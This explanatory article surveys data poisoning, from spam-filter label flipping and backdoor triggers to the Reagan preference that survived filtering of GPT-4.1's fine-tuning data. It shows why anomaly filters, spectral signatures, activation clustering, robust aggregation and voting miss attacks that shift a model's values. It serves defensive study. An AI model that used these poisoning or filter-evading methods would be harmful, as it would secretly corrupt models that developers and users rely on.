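# Why classic data-poisoning defenses fail against attacks on a model's values

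## Data poisoning and the attacks that classic defenses were built for

Data poisoning means changing a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the model itself, because developers gather training data from users, contractors and the open web, and anyone who supplies part of it can try to influence the model's behavior.

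Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports that a message is or isn't spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described spammer groups that reported masses of their own spam as "not spam", and counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Each poisoned sample was mislabeled, and anyone who opened the message could see the error.

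In the second case, described in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on short answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. Another model, which had been told to admire Ronald Reagan, wrote the answers. Before training, the researchers removed every answer that mentioned or hinted at Reagan, using about a hundred search patterns and a second language model as a judge. The remaining answers looked harmless to them. But when they asked the trained GPT-4.1 fifty versions of "name your favourite...", it named Reagan 80% of the time, even when they had also deleted a random tenth of the data. Models trained on clean answers almost never named him.

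Most defenses against data poisoning were developed for cases like the first. They search for samples that are odd, wrong or harmful to accuracy, and the Reagan samples don't appear to be any of these.

### How a model learns from data

A *training sample* is one item that the model learns from, such as an email. Its *label* is the answer the model should give for it, here "spam" or "legitimate". The *loss* is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the label. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the whole of training as one minimization:

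$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} L\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $F_\Theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\Theta$, $x_i$ is a sample, $z_i$ its label, $L$ the loss and $S$ the number of samples. Each sample adds a term to the sum, so it has some influence on the final parameters.

The *gradient* lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, meaning how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. Suppose a filter gives an email a 90% chance of being spam. If the label is "spam", the usual logarithmic loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If someone has changed the label to "legitimate", the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The slope with respect to the filter's raw spam score (the log-odds of spam) is −0.1 in the first case and +0.9 in the second. The false label therefore pushes the score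 down nine times as hard as the true label would have pushed it up.

Language models learn by the same kind of procedure, usually in three stages.

In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. The label is whatever comes next, so nobody has to assign it. Developers process web pages before training on them, and a poisoned page has to get through every step to affect the model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) lists the steps: extracting the text, identifying the language, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. The quality filters are often classifiers that score a page by its resemblance to Wikipedia or its educational value.

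In the next stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers, which take the place of labels. These datasets are far smaller. Alpaca, which Draganov and colleagues used, has 52,000 pairs.

In *preference training*, people or other models compare answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answer they prefer. The label is now a judgment about which answer is better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ways to reduce unsafe outputs.

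### Access, knowledge and goal

A *threat model* describes what an attacker can change, knows and wants. Research on data poisoning is normally organized by threat model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) sorts fifteen years of poisoning research this way and arranges the defenses to match. The taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

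Attackers' access varies widely, from a spammer who can only send mail and press a button to a contractor who trains a model for someone else and can alter anything. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use "data poisoning" for attacks that change only the training data and "model poisoning" for attacks that also interfere with the training procedure. They also make a distinction that matters for defenders, between *dirty-label* attacks, in which the poisoned samples carry wrong labels, and *clean-label* attacks, in which a human checker would judge every label correct.

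A white-box attacker knows the model completely, a black-box attacker can only query it, and a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the training data or the architecture.

In the older literature, attackers mostly aim to cause errors. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes attacks that let spam through from attacks that block legitimate mail, and attacks on one kind of message from attacks on mail in general. All four types make a classifier give wrong answers, so a defense that checks for wrong answers suits them well. Such a defense has much less to detect when the attacker wants a chatbot to have a favorite president.

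### Spam filters and flipped labels

Much of the early work on data poisoning, in the 2000s, dealt with spam filters. Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, which scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Their attacker sent spam full of ordinary words. When the user correctly marked these messages as spam, the filter gave those words bad scores and began removing legitimate mail from the inbox. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 were enough to make the filter useless.

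The messages in that attack were correctly labeled but absurdly long. When they made up 2% of the mail, they contained between six and seven times as many words as the whole original dataset. The attacker wanted people to lose mail or give up on the filter, and the attack left behind both the long emails and a collapse in accuracy.

*Label flipping* is simpler: the attacker gives some samples the wrong label without changing the samples themselves. For example, a toy spam filter might count suspicious words and draw its boundary halfway between the average legitimate email and the average spam email. Suppose three legitimate emails contain 1, 2 and 3 suspicious words, and three spam emails contain 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 2 and 8, so the boundary is 5. If an attacker relabels the spam emails with 7 and 8 words as legitimate, the legitimate average rises to 4.2, the spam average rises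 to 9, and the boundary moves to 6.6. The filter then lets through a new spam email with 6 suspicious words, which it would have caught before.

In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert studied which labels an attacker with a fixed budget should flip to do the most damage to support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible gap. On one artificial dataset of 100 training points, 20 well-chosen flips raised the error rate from 3.2% to 32.4%, while 20 random flips hardly changed it. On many of the ten real datasets, flipping 10% of the labels made one type of support vector machine no more accurate than a coin toss. They concluded that when there is an adversary, it may be too optimistic to assume that labeling mistakes are random, as some robust methods do.

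An attacker who can also design the sample needs even less. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, also from 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov added a single crafted image to 100 handwritten digits, which raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed that the attacker knew all the training data, which they admitted was generally unrealistic, and could choose the added image's label. They thought the second assumption might fail for spam filters, where users do the labeling, but the Gmail spammers got around this by submitting reports themselves.

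In all these cases the attacker wanted the model to make mistakes. The attacks left traces in the form of labels that differed from those of similar samples and an error rate that anyone with a trustworthy test set could measure.

### Abnormal updates in distributed training

Large models train on many machines at once. In a common arrangement each machine, or worker, computes a gradient on its own share of the data and sends it to a central server, which averages the gradients and updates the model. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, asked what happens if some workers send whatever they like. ("Byzantine" is the term in computer science for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.)

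Their first result is a short proof that one such worker is enough. Suppose $n$ workers send vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$, and the last worker wants the average to equal some vector $U$ of its operator's choosing. It sends

$$V_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i$$

and the average comes out as exactly $U$. With ten workers and a single parameter, if nine honest workers send +1 and the attacker wants −1, the attacker sends −19. The sum is −10 and the average −1, so the model steps in the wrong direction. Weighted averages fail in the same way, as long as the attacker's weight is not zero. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) reaches the same verdict on plain averaging: a single faulty machine can completely skew it.

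To calculate the exact value, the attacker must know what the other workers sent, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. The attacker aims to stop training from settling on a good model, or to steer it somewhere else. The trace left by the attack is the bad update, such as the −19, a vector that is much too long or points far away from the others. A stalled process or a lopsided division of the data can also produce bad updates without malice.

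This attacker tampers with updates rather than the data. But a poisoned sample also affects the model through its gradient, so a method that limits the influence of outlying updates can defend against outlying samples too.

### Backdoors with a fixed trigger

A *backdoor* is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. Gu and colleagues introduced it to image recognition in 2017. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model and checks the result on held-out images. The attacker must produce a model that scores well on the customer's images but fails on images with the trigger.

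They built such a model for US traffic signs by adding copies of training images with a small sticker on the sign and a false label. When the sticker was a yellow square, the model classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered images. They also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a model for handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner of the image was enough to trigger the misclassification.

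So accuracy, which exposed the flipped labels, reveals almost nothing here. The attack still leaves a clear trace in the data, where the same patch recurs, always with a wrong label. It also left a trace in the trained traffic-sign model, where groups of artificial neurons became active only when the sticker was present. Early attacks on language models used the same method, with a meaningless string such as "cf" in place of the sticker.

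*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) ranks poisoning attacks by how much counting it takes to find their traces. The crudest attacks change the number of samples. The next level changes how often a single feature occurs, which a defender with clean statistics can check feature by feature. A recurring sticker or an inflated vocabulary would show up at one of these levels. An attack that changes only how features go together is harder to find. For example, suppose half of 100 portraits have hats and half have smiles, with no connection between the two, so there are 25 portraits in each of the four combinations. An attacker edits the set so that 35 people have both, 35 have neither, and 15 have each one alone. There are still 50 hats and 50 smiles, but the correlation has risen from 0 to 0.4. To notice the change, the defender must compare pairs of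 features, and a thousand features make almost half a million pairs.

### Measuring detection and attack success

Two numbers describe a filter that removes suspect samples. The *true positive rate* is the share of poisoned samples that it removes, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean samples that it removes by mistake. If 50 of 1,000 samples are poisoned, and a filter removes 45 of those along with 19 clean ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. A filter that deletes samples at random has equal rates, so a true positive rate means little until one sees the other number. (In writing about spam, a "false positive" is usually a legitimate email that lands in the spam folder, which is a different thing.)

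The *attack success rate* is the share of test inputs on which the trained model does what the attacker wanted, such as the 90.3% of marked stop signs or the 80% of questions answered with "Reagan". Researchers usually report it next to the model's performance on ordinary inputs, because an attack that ruins that performance is easy to notice.

Draganov and colleagues measured all three for two simple filters that had no information about the attack. One compares word frequencies with those in an ordinary dataset. The other is a language model that looks for suspicious themes in a portion of the data and then removes the samples that match them. They tested both filters on the Reagan data and on an older backdoor whose trigger is the made-up word "BadMagick".

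| Filter | True positive rate, "BadMagick" | True positive rate, Reagan | False positive rate, clean answers | Attack success on GPT-4.1 after filtering, Reagan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 100% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 86% |
| Language-model judge | 100% | 0.1% | 7.8% | 74% |

Both filters removed every sample with the made-up word. On the Reagan data, the word-frequency filter did about as well as random deletion, and the judge removed a smaller share of the poisoned answers than of the clean ones. The success rates after filtering were on either side of 80%, the rate after randomly deleting a tenth of the data. With fifty questions, a six-point gap is a difference of three answers.

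## How the classic defenses work and what each one assumes

A defender can remove suspect samples before training, limit how much any sample or contributor can change the model during training, or examine and repair the model after training. Li and colleagues sort poisoning defenses by these stages. Most of the methods below come from work on classifiers between 2008 and 2022, and researchers still use and refine them.

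### Filters that remove unusual samples

Before training, an *anomaly filter* removes the samples that look least like the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain the reasoning in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Poisoned samples that resemble clean ones would barely change the model, so the attacker has to add samples that differ from the clean ones. Removing the most unusual samples should therefore remove the poison.

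Each filter gives every sample an anomaly score and removes the highest-scoring samples in each class, for example the top 5%. The filters differ in how they calculate the score. In the table, $x$ is a sample written as a list of numbers, $y$ is its label (one of two classes), and $\mu_y$ is the average of all samples with that label. $F_\Theta$ is a model trained on the unfiltered dataset, and the columns of $B$ are the main directions in which the data vary.

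| Filter | Score | Samples with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Class center | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ | Far from the average of their class |
| Slab | $\lvert(\mu_1-\mu_2)\cdot(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ | Far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Nearest neighbors | Distance from $x$ to its fifth-nearest neighbor | Few other samples nearby |
| Training loss | $L(F_\Theta(x),\,y)$ | The trained model still gets them wrong |
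| Subspace | $\lVert x-BB^\top x\rVert$ | Vary in ways that most samples don't |

The toy spam filter from the previous section shows a weakness of the class-center score. After the attacker relabeled two spam emails, the "legitimate" class contained emails with 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 suspicious words, and its average was 4.2. Each email's score is its distance from that average, so the scores are 3.2, 2.2, 1.2, 2.8 and 3.8. The defender who removes the highest-scoring email removes the poisoned one with 8 suspicious words, but the next highest is the clean email with 1, so removing two emails leaves the poisoned email with 7 in the data. This happens because the poisoned emails raised the average, and the defender has only the mixed data to compute it from.

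Even so, none of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters. (They then designed attacks that did.)

### Checking labels and measuring harm

A flipped label usually differs from the labels of similar samples, so the defender finds the few training samples closest to $x$ and flags $x$ if most of them have a different label. If the attacker in the toy example flips only the email with 8 suspicious words, its two nearest neighbors, with 7 and 9, are both labeled spam, and the check flags it. If the attacker also flips the email with 7, each flipped email has one neighbor with each label, and the check flags neither.

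For images, defenders usually compare *representations* instead of pixels. An image's representation is the list of numbers that one of a neural network's later layers produces for it. Comparing these can also expose some clean-label attacks, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a nearest-neighbor defense against them. Suppose an attacker imperceptibly alters a photo of a dog until the network represents it as it would a frog. A person would agree with the label "dog", but the photo's nearest neighbors are now frogs, so the label still stands out.

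*Reject on negative impact*, or RONI, measures harm instead of similarity. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it against their own attack on SpamBayes, in which spam stuffed with ordinary words made the filter block legitimate mail. The defender trains the filter with and without the email in question and compares the results on a separate validation set:

$$\text{impact}(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\Big[C\big(T_j\cup\{x\},\,V_j\big)-C\big(T_j,\,V_j\big)\Big]$$

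Here $C(T,V)$ is the number of messages in the validation set $V$ that a filter trained on $T$ classifies correctly. The defender repeats the comparison with five random pairs of sets and rejects the email if the impact is strongly negative.

Nelson and colleagues used training sets of 20 messages and validation sets of 50. Adding an attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while adding an ordinary spam email reduced it by an average of at most 4.4. With a threshold between those numbers, the defense caught every attack email and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam emails. The small training sets made attack emails easier to detect, because one email among 21 has far more influence than one among 10,000.

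RONI failed against a more focused attack, in which the attacker fills spam with words from one email that the victim is going to receive, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. A filter trained on this spam tends to block the bid. But the bid isn't in the validation set, and the damage may not show on the messages that are. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) raise the same problem for backdoors, since a defender who has no inputs with the trigger can't measure the harm it does. They add that RONI's repeated retraining is infeasible for deep neural networks.

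### Spectral signatures

A backdoor trigger gives the poisoned samples something in common, which a defender can detect without knowing what the trigger is. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) showed that training makes detection easier. The trigger predicts the attacker's label very well, so the network learns to amplify it. The representations of the poisoned images then move away from those of clean images with the same label, all in much the same direction.

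A shared shift increases the variance in that direction. Suppose that the clean samples of a class have mean 0 and variance 1 along some direction, and that a fraction $e$ of the class is poisoned and lies $d$ standard deviations away, with the same spread. The overall mean moves to $ed$. The clean group is now centered $ed$ from the overall mean, and the poisoned group $(1-e)d$ from it, so the variance is

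$$1+(1-e)(ed)^2+e\big((1-e)d\big)^2 \;=\; 1+e(1-e)d^2$$

With $e$ = 5% and $d$ = 6, this comes to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 2.71. If the variance in other directions is around 1, 2.71 is easy to see. But if only 0.5% of the samples are poisoned, the variance is 1.18, and if 5% are poisoned but the shift is a single standard deviation, it is 1.05. Ordinary differences between directions could easily hide either increase.

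The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, compute the representation $R(x_i)$ of every sample with that label, and subtract the average representation $\bar R$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. (This is the top singular vector, and the word "spectral" refers to this kind of calculation.)
4. Give each sample the score $\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
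5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples expected, and train a new network on the rest.

In the worked example, the average score is 1.09 for clean samples and 33.49 for poisoned ones. If the class has 1,000 samples and the defender expects at most 50 to be poisoned, the defender removes 75, including at least 25 clean ones.

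Tran and colleagues proved that the poisoned and clean samples separate reliably if $d^2$ is at least $6/e$, though they didn't try to find the smallest constant that would work. For a poison fraction of 5%, this bound requires a shift of about 11 standard deviations. The proof therefore doesn't cover the example with a shift of 6, although a defender would probably still notice it.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes. One attack added airplanes with a single altered pixel to the "bird" class. For clean birds, the three largest singular values, which measure the spread along the main directions, were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. With the poisoned images included, they were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130, so the spread along one direction was now much larger than along the others. In 13 of 18 tests with 250 poisoned images, the filter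 left at most one of them in the data. In the worst case it left 57, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

The same calculation on raw pixels didn't detect the poison, so the defense needs a network that has already learned to recognize the trigger. It also needs the poison, rather than the clean images, to cause enough of the variation. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and the filter still removed nearly all the poison.

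Spectral signatures remain in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models trained on program code, where poisoning 1% of the data gave every tested attack a 100% success rate. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them to identify samples that are probably poisoned.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering also looks for a pattern within a whole class. Chen and colleagues note that a backdoored network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It labels an ordinary speed-limit sign based on the features of speed-limit signs, but gives a doctored stop sign the same label based on the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. The activity in the network's last hidden layer should therefore differ between the two images.

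The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the network's activity for every training sample. Then, for each label separately, the defender compresses each record to about ten numbers and splits the samples into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means produces two clusters even when all the data are clean, so the defender still has to check whether one of them is poisoned.

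One way to tell whether a cluster is poisoned is to compare the sizes of the two clusters. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, but in a class with 15% poison the smaller cluster usually held about 15% of the samples. Another way is to measure how clearly the clusters are separated. The most reliable way was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify that cluster's samples. The samples are probably clean if the network mostly gives them their existing labels. If it mostly assigns them to another class, they are probably poisoned and probably came from that class.

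Chen and colleagues tried this on film reviews. They added the made-up word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labeled them negative. The "negative" class split into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and the typical words of the smaller one included "good" and "fun" as well as the made-up word. The method perfectly separated poisoned from clean data for both reviews and traffic signs, and was 99.97% accurate for handwritten digits with 10% poison. Clustering the raw digit images was only 58.6% accurate.

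These results depend on the poison making up less than half of the class and on the network representing poisoned and clean samples differently. The 2021 *Overview of Backdoor Attacks* reports that the second condition fails when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, so the two groups can't be separated well.

Both limits matter for a more recent audio test. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) added a faint clap to a tenth of the one-second recordings in a class of miscellaneous words and relabeled those recordings "left". A classifier trained on this data then labeled 99.75% of recordings from that class "left" when they contained the clap.

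One defense trained a separate network without labels, so false labels couldn't affect its representations. It grouped the recordings into 1,000 clusters, kept only those with the most common label in their cluster, and then repeated the process with refined representations. This removed 99.72% of the poisoned recordings and 5.5% of the clean ones, and the attack success rate fell to 0.25%. The defense removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings in nine of the eleven attacks tested, and never more than 8% of the clean ones.

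In one exception, the trigger was a clap at half volume instead of a tenth. The defense removed only 0.02% of the poisoned recordings, probably because recordings with the louder clap formed their own clusters, in which the false label was the most common. The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. In the other exception, the trigger was a dog's bark. The defense removed 97.6% of the poisoned recordings, but the attack still succeeded 22% of the time with the roughly 130 that remained.

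Thebaud and colleagues also ran the two older methods against the faint clap. Activation clustering removed 4% of the poison and 24% of the clean data, while the spectral filter removed 70% of the poison and 43% of the clean data. With either method, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time. They suggest that the large amount of poison may be the reason, and their figures support this. There were about 5,400 poisoned recordings and only 3,577 genuine ones labeled "left", so most of the class was poisoned. The new method still worked because it grouped recordings by sound, and nine in ten recordings of the miscellaneous words still had the right label.

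### Robust aggregation and gradient clipping

When many machines train a model together, the server can replace the plain average of their updates with a rule that a few bad updates can't control. This is *robust aggregation*. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyze two such rules, which the server applies to each parameter separately. One takes the median of the workers' values. The other, the *trimmed mean*, drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest:

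$$\text{trmean}_\beta=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m}\sum_{x\in U}x$$

Here $m$ is the number of workers, $\beta$ is the fraction that the server drops at each end, and $U$ is the set of values that remain. In the earlier example, nine honest workers sent +1 and an attacker sent −19, which made the average −1. The median is +1. With $\beta$ = 10%, the server drops the −19 and one of the +1s, and the trimmed mean is also +1.

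*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and selects one of them. Suppose there are $n$ workers, of which at most $f$ are bad. The server gives each update $V_i$ a score based on its distance from the $n-f-2$ updates closest to it, a group written $N(i)$:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2$$

It then uses the update with the lowest score. With ten workers and $f$ = 1, the sum covers the seven closest updates. Each honest worker in the example scores 0, and the attacker scores 7 × 20² = 2,800.

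Krum ignores the most distant updates because two colluding attackers could otherwise beat it. If the server summed each update's distances to all the others, one attacker could send an extreme update to drag the overall average far away, and the other could send an update exactly at the new average, which always has the smallest total.

The proof for Krum requires $2f+2<n$, so ten workers can include at most three bad ones. It also requires the spread of the honest updates to be small compared with the length of the true gradient. If honest updates vary widely, a bad update can sit among them without being an outlier.

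*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared distance between the update selected by a slightly modified Krum and the honest average is at most $6\big(1+\tfrac{f}{n-2f}\big)$ times the variance of the honest updates, where $f$ of the $n$ workers are bad. With ten workers, this factor is 6.75 if one is bad and 18 if four are. In practice, people often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

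Yin and colleagues also worked out how much harm bad workers can do when the server uses the best possible rule. For a large class of well-behaved problems, the error in the learned parameters is, apart from constants and some smaller factors, at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of bad workers and $n$ is now the number of samples on each machine. The trimmed mean achieves this rate. With 100 workers and 10,000 samples each, both terms are 0.001 if a tenth of the workers are bad, so the attack roughly doubles the error. If every worker has four times as much data, both terms halve, even though the fraction of bad workers is the same. More data bring the honest updates closer together, and an attacker who wants to stay within their range has less room.

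*Gradient clipping* limits the length of each gradient $g$ to some maximum $C$:

$$g\;\rightarrow\;g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

With $C$ = 1, the attacker's −19 becomes −1, and the average of the ten updates is 0.8. If three of the ten came from such attackers, the average would be 0.4. Clipping doesn't change a gradient's direction, so many small gradients that point the same way still add up. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) lists limits on gradient size among several robust training methods that often make the model noticeably less accurate.

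Yang and colleagues' defense uses gradients to filter samples. It targets attacks that alter correctly labeled images imperceptibly so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. When they trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, only 8% of those images were responsible for the attack's success. These images didn't have the highest loss, so discarding high-loss samples removed more clean images and didn't stop the attack. But early in training, the gradients of the responsible images moved away from those of their class and from each other. Dropping images with isolated gradients made the attacks ineffective with little loss of accuracy.

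### Separate partitions and voting

Voting doesn't require the defender to find the poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and uses the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each sample to a part based only on that sample's content. For images, the formula is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by $k$. An attacker who adds or deletes a sample therefore can't move any other sample to a different part.

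Each added or deleted sample changes one part of the data, and so at most one vote. Suppose that 250 classifiers look at a traffic sign, and 180 vote "stop", 50 vote "speed limit" and 20 vote for other signs. The worst an attacker can do with one sample is to turn a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap by two. The gap is 130, so the attacker needs 65 samples to reach a tie at 115 votes each. In general, the answer is safe against

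$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added or deleted samples, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. (The exact figure here is 65 or 64, depending on which answer wins a tie.) To alter an existing sample, an attacker in effect deletes it and adds another, which can affect two parts, so the limit for altered samples is 32. Levine and Feizi also have a version for attackers who can only flip labels. It assigns samples to parts without using their labels, so each flip affects only one vote.

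This guarantee, called a *certificate*, holds whatever the poisoned samples look like, even if the attacker knows how the defense works. It covers a choice from a fixed list of answers, and it doesn't guarantee that the winning answer is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data.

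This defense lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from a small part of the data. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi used 3,000 parts of about 20 images each. The individual classifiers were right only half the time, but together they were 93.4% accurate, and for at least half of the test images, the answer was guaranteed not to change if up to 509 training samples were added or deleted. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, 50 parts gave an accuracy of 70.2% and a guarantee against nine added or deleted samples. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee to five samples.

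*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by letting several classifiers share each piece of data in a controlled way. All these versions require the number of poisoned samples to be small compared with the whole dataset, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. With $k$ classifiers, no certificate can exceed $k/2$.

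### Trusted data

Several defenses need data the defender knows is clean. RONI needs a clean validation set, and detectors that compare feature frequencies, like those Mohus and colleagues describe, need frequencies from clean data. Chen and colleagues warn that anomaly filters become much less effective when the defender has no clean data to define what is normal.

Repairing a trained model usually takes trusted data too. In *pruning*, the defender runs clean inputs through the network and removes the neurons that stay inactive, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. The defender keeps removing neurons until accuracy on a trusted test set has dropped by a chosen amount, then trains the network a little further. Chen and colleagues object that this makes the model less accurate and that trusted data are expensive to collect. Other repairs they discuss need between 10,000 and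 60,000 trusted images for handwritten digits. Activation clustering doesn't require trusted data, although a clean sample helps the defender judge how well separated two clusters would normally be.

### Six assumptions

These defenses depend on six assumptions, though none of them needs all six.

1. Poison looks different. Anomaly filters need poisoned samples to differ from clean ones in their content, their loss or their gradients. Spectral signatures and activation clustering need a difference in the network's representations.
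2. A sample's wrongness can be checked. Label checks work because a stop sign labeled "speed limit" has a correct label, which similar samples can reveal.
3. Damage shows in measured performance. RONI rejects an email because the filter makes more mistakes after training on it.
4. Poison is a minority, and more clean data weaken it. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and voting all require this, and activation clustering requires it within each class.
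5. Samples can be judged one at a time. Label checks, RONI and most anomaly filters give a separate verdict on each sample. Spectral signatures and activation clustering rely on this less, because they first look for a pattern across a whole class.
6. Trusted reference data exist. The defender has clean samples, or at least reliable statistics about them, with which to compare the suspect data or test the trained model.

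## What counts as an attack on a model's values

A *value-shifting attack* changes how a model ranks or endorses options across many prompts, while leaving its abilities roughly unchanged. Someone deliberately chooses training data to cause this change, either without the developer's permission or without telling the people who rely on the model.

Draganov and colleagues' Reagan data would fit this definition if an outsider slipped them into a developer's training set. The new preference appeared in answers to many questions, and a test of arithmetic or coding wouldn't measure it.

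### Values as patterns of choice

A *value* here is a model's stable tendency to favor some options over others, as shown in what it writes and does. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) used a similar definition to study 308,210 conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. The study counted any normative consideration that seemed to influence an answer to a subjective question, judging this from the answers "rather than claims about intrinsic model properties". For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, this could count as valuing "personal agency", even if Claude never used the phrase.

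This definition doesn't require the model to have experiences or beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat belief in the same way. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases, such as patients who might need a test for kidney disease. They then tried to predict some of a model's answers from the others, using a single number to represent its degree of belief. The predictions were accurate for the most capable models, so the number is useful whether or not the model believes anything. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends keeping words like "belief" and "desire" for carefully specified functional roles, and the role of a "value" here is to predict choices.

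Asking a model to describe its values isn't enough to determine what they are. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from those their choices revealed.

### Measuring a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, and presented the options in both orders. They then fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number that stands for how strongly the model favors it. Models don't always repeat their answers, so each utility has an average and a variance. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

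$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi(d/s)$$

Here $d$ is the average for $x$ minus the average for $y$, and $s$ is the square root of the sum of their variances. The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability.

Suppose every variance is 0.5, so that $s$ is 1. If $x$ and $y$ have the same average, the model chooses each of them half the time. If poisoned data raise the average for $x$ by 1, the model chooses $x$ over $y$ 84% of the time. Against a third outcome whose average was originally 2 higher than that of $x$, the model now chooses $x$ 16% of the time, up from 2%. This one change affects every comparison that involves $x$, which is why the definition refers to many prompts and excludes an attack that alters the answer to only one question.

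Researchers disagree about how coherent these rankings are. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models rarely had circular preferences, such as $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a harder test, which arranged weaker and stronger versions of 100 of the same outcomes on seven-step ladders. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should choose it at least as often over any fixed alternative, and even one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. GPT-5.4 passed on 41% of the ladder comparisons, or 59% when it could reason first. But even a model with an inconsistent ranking has tendencies that training data can change.

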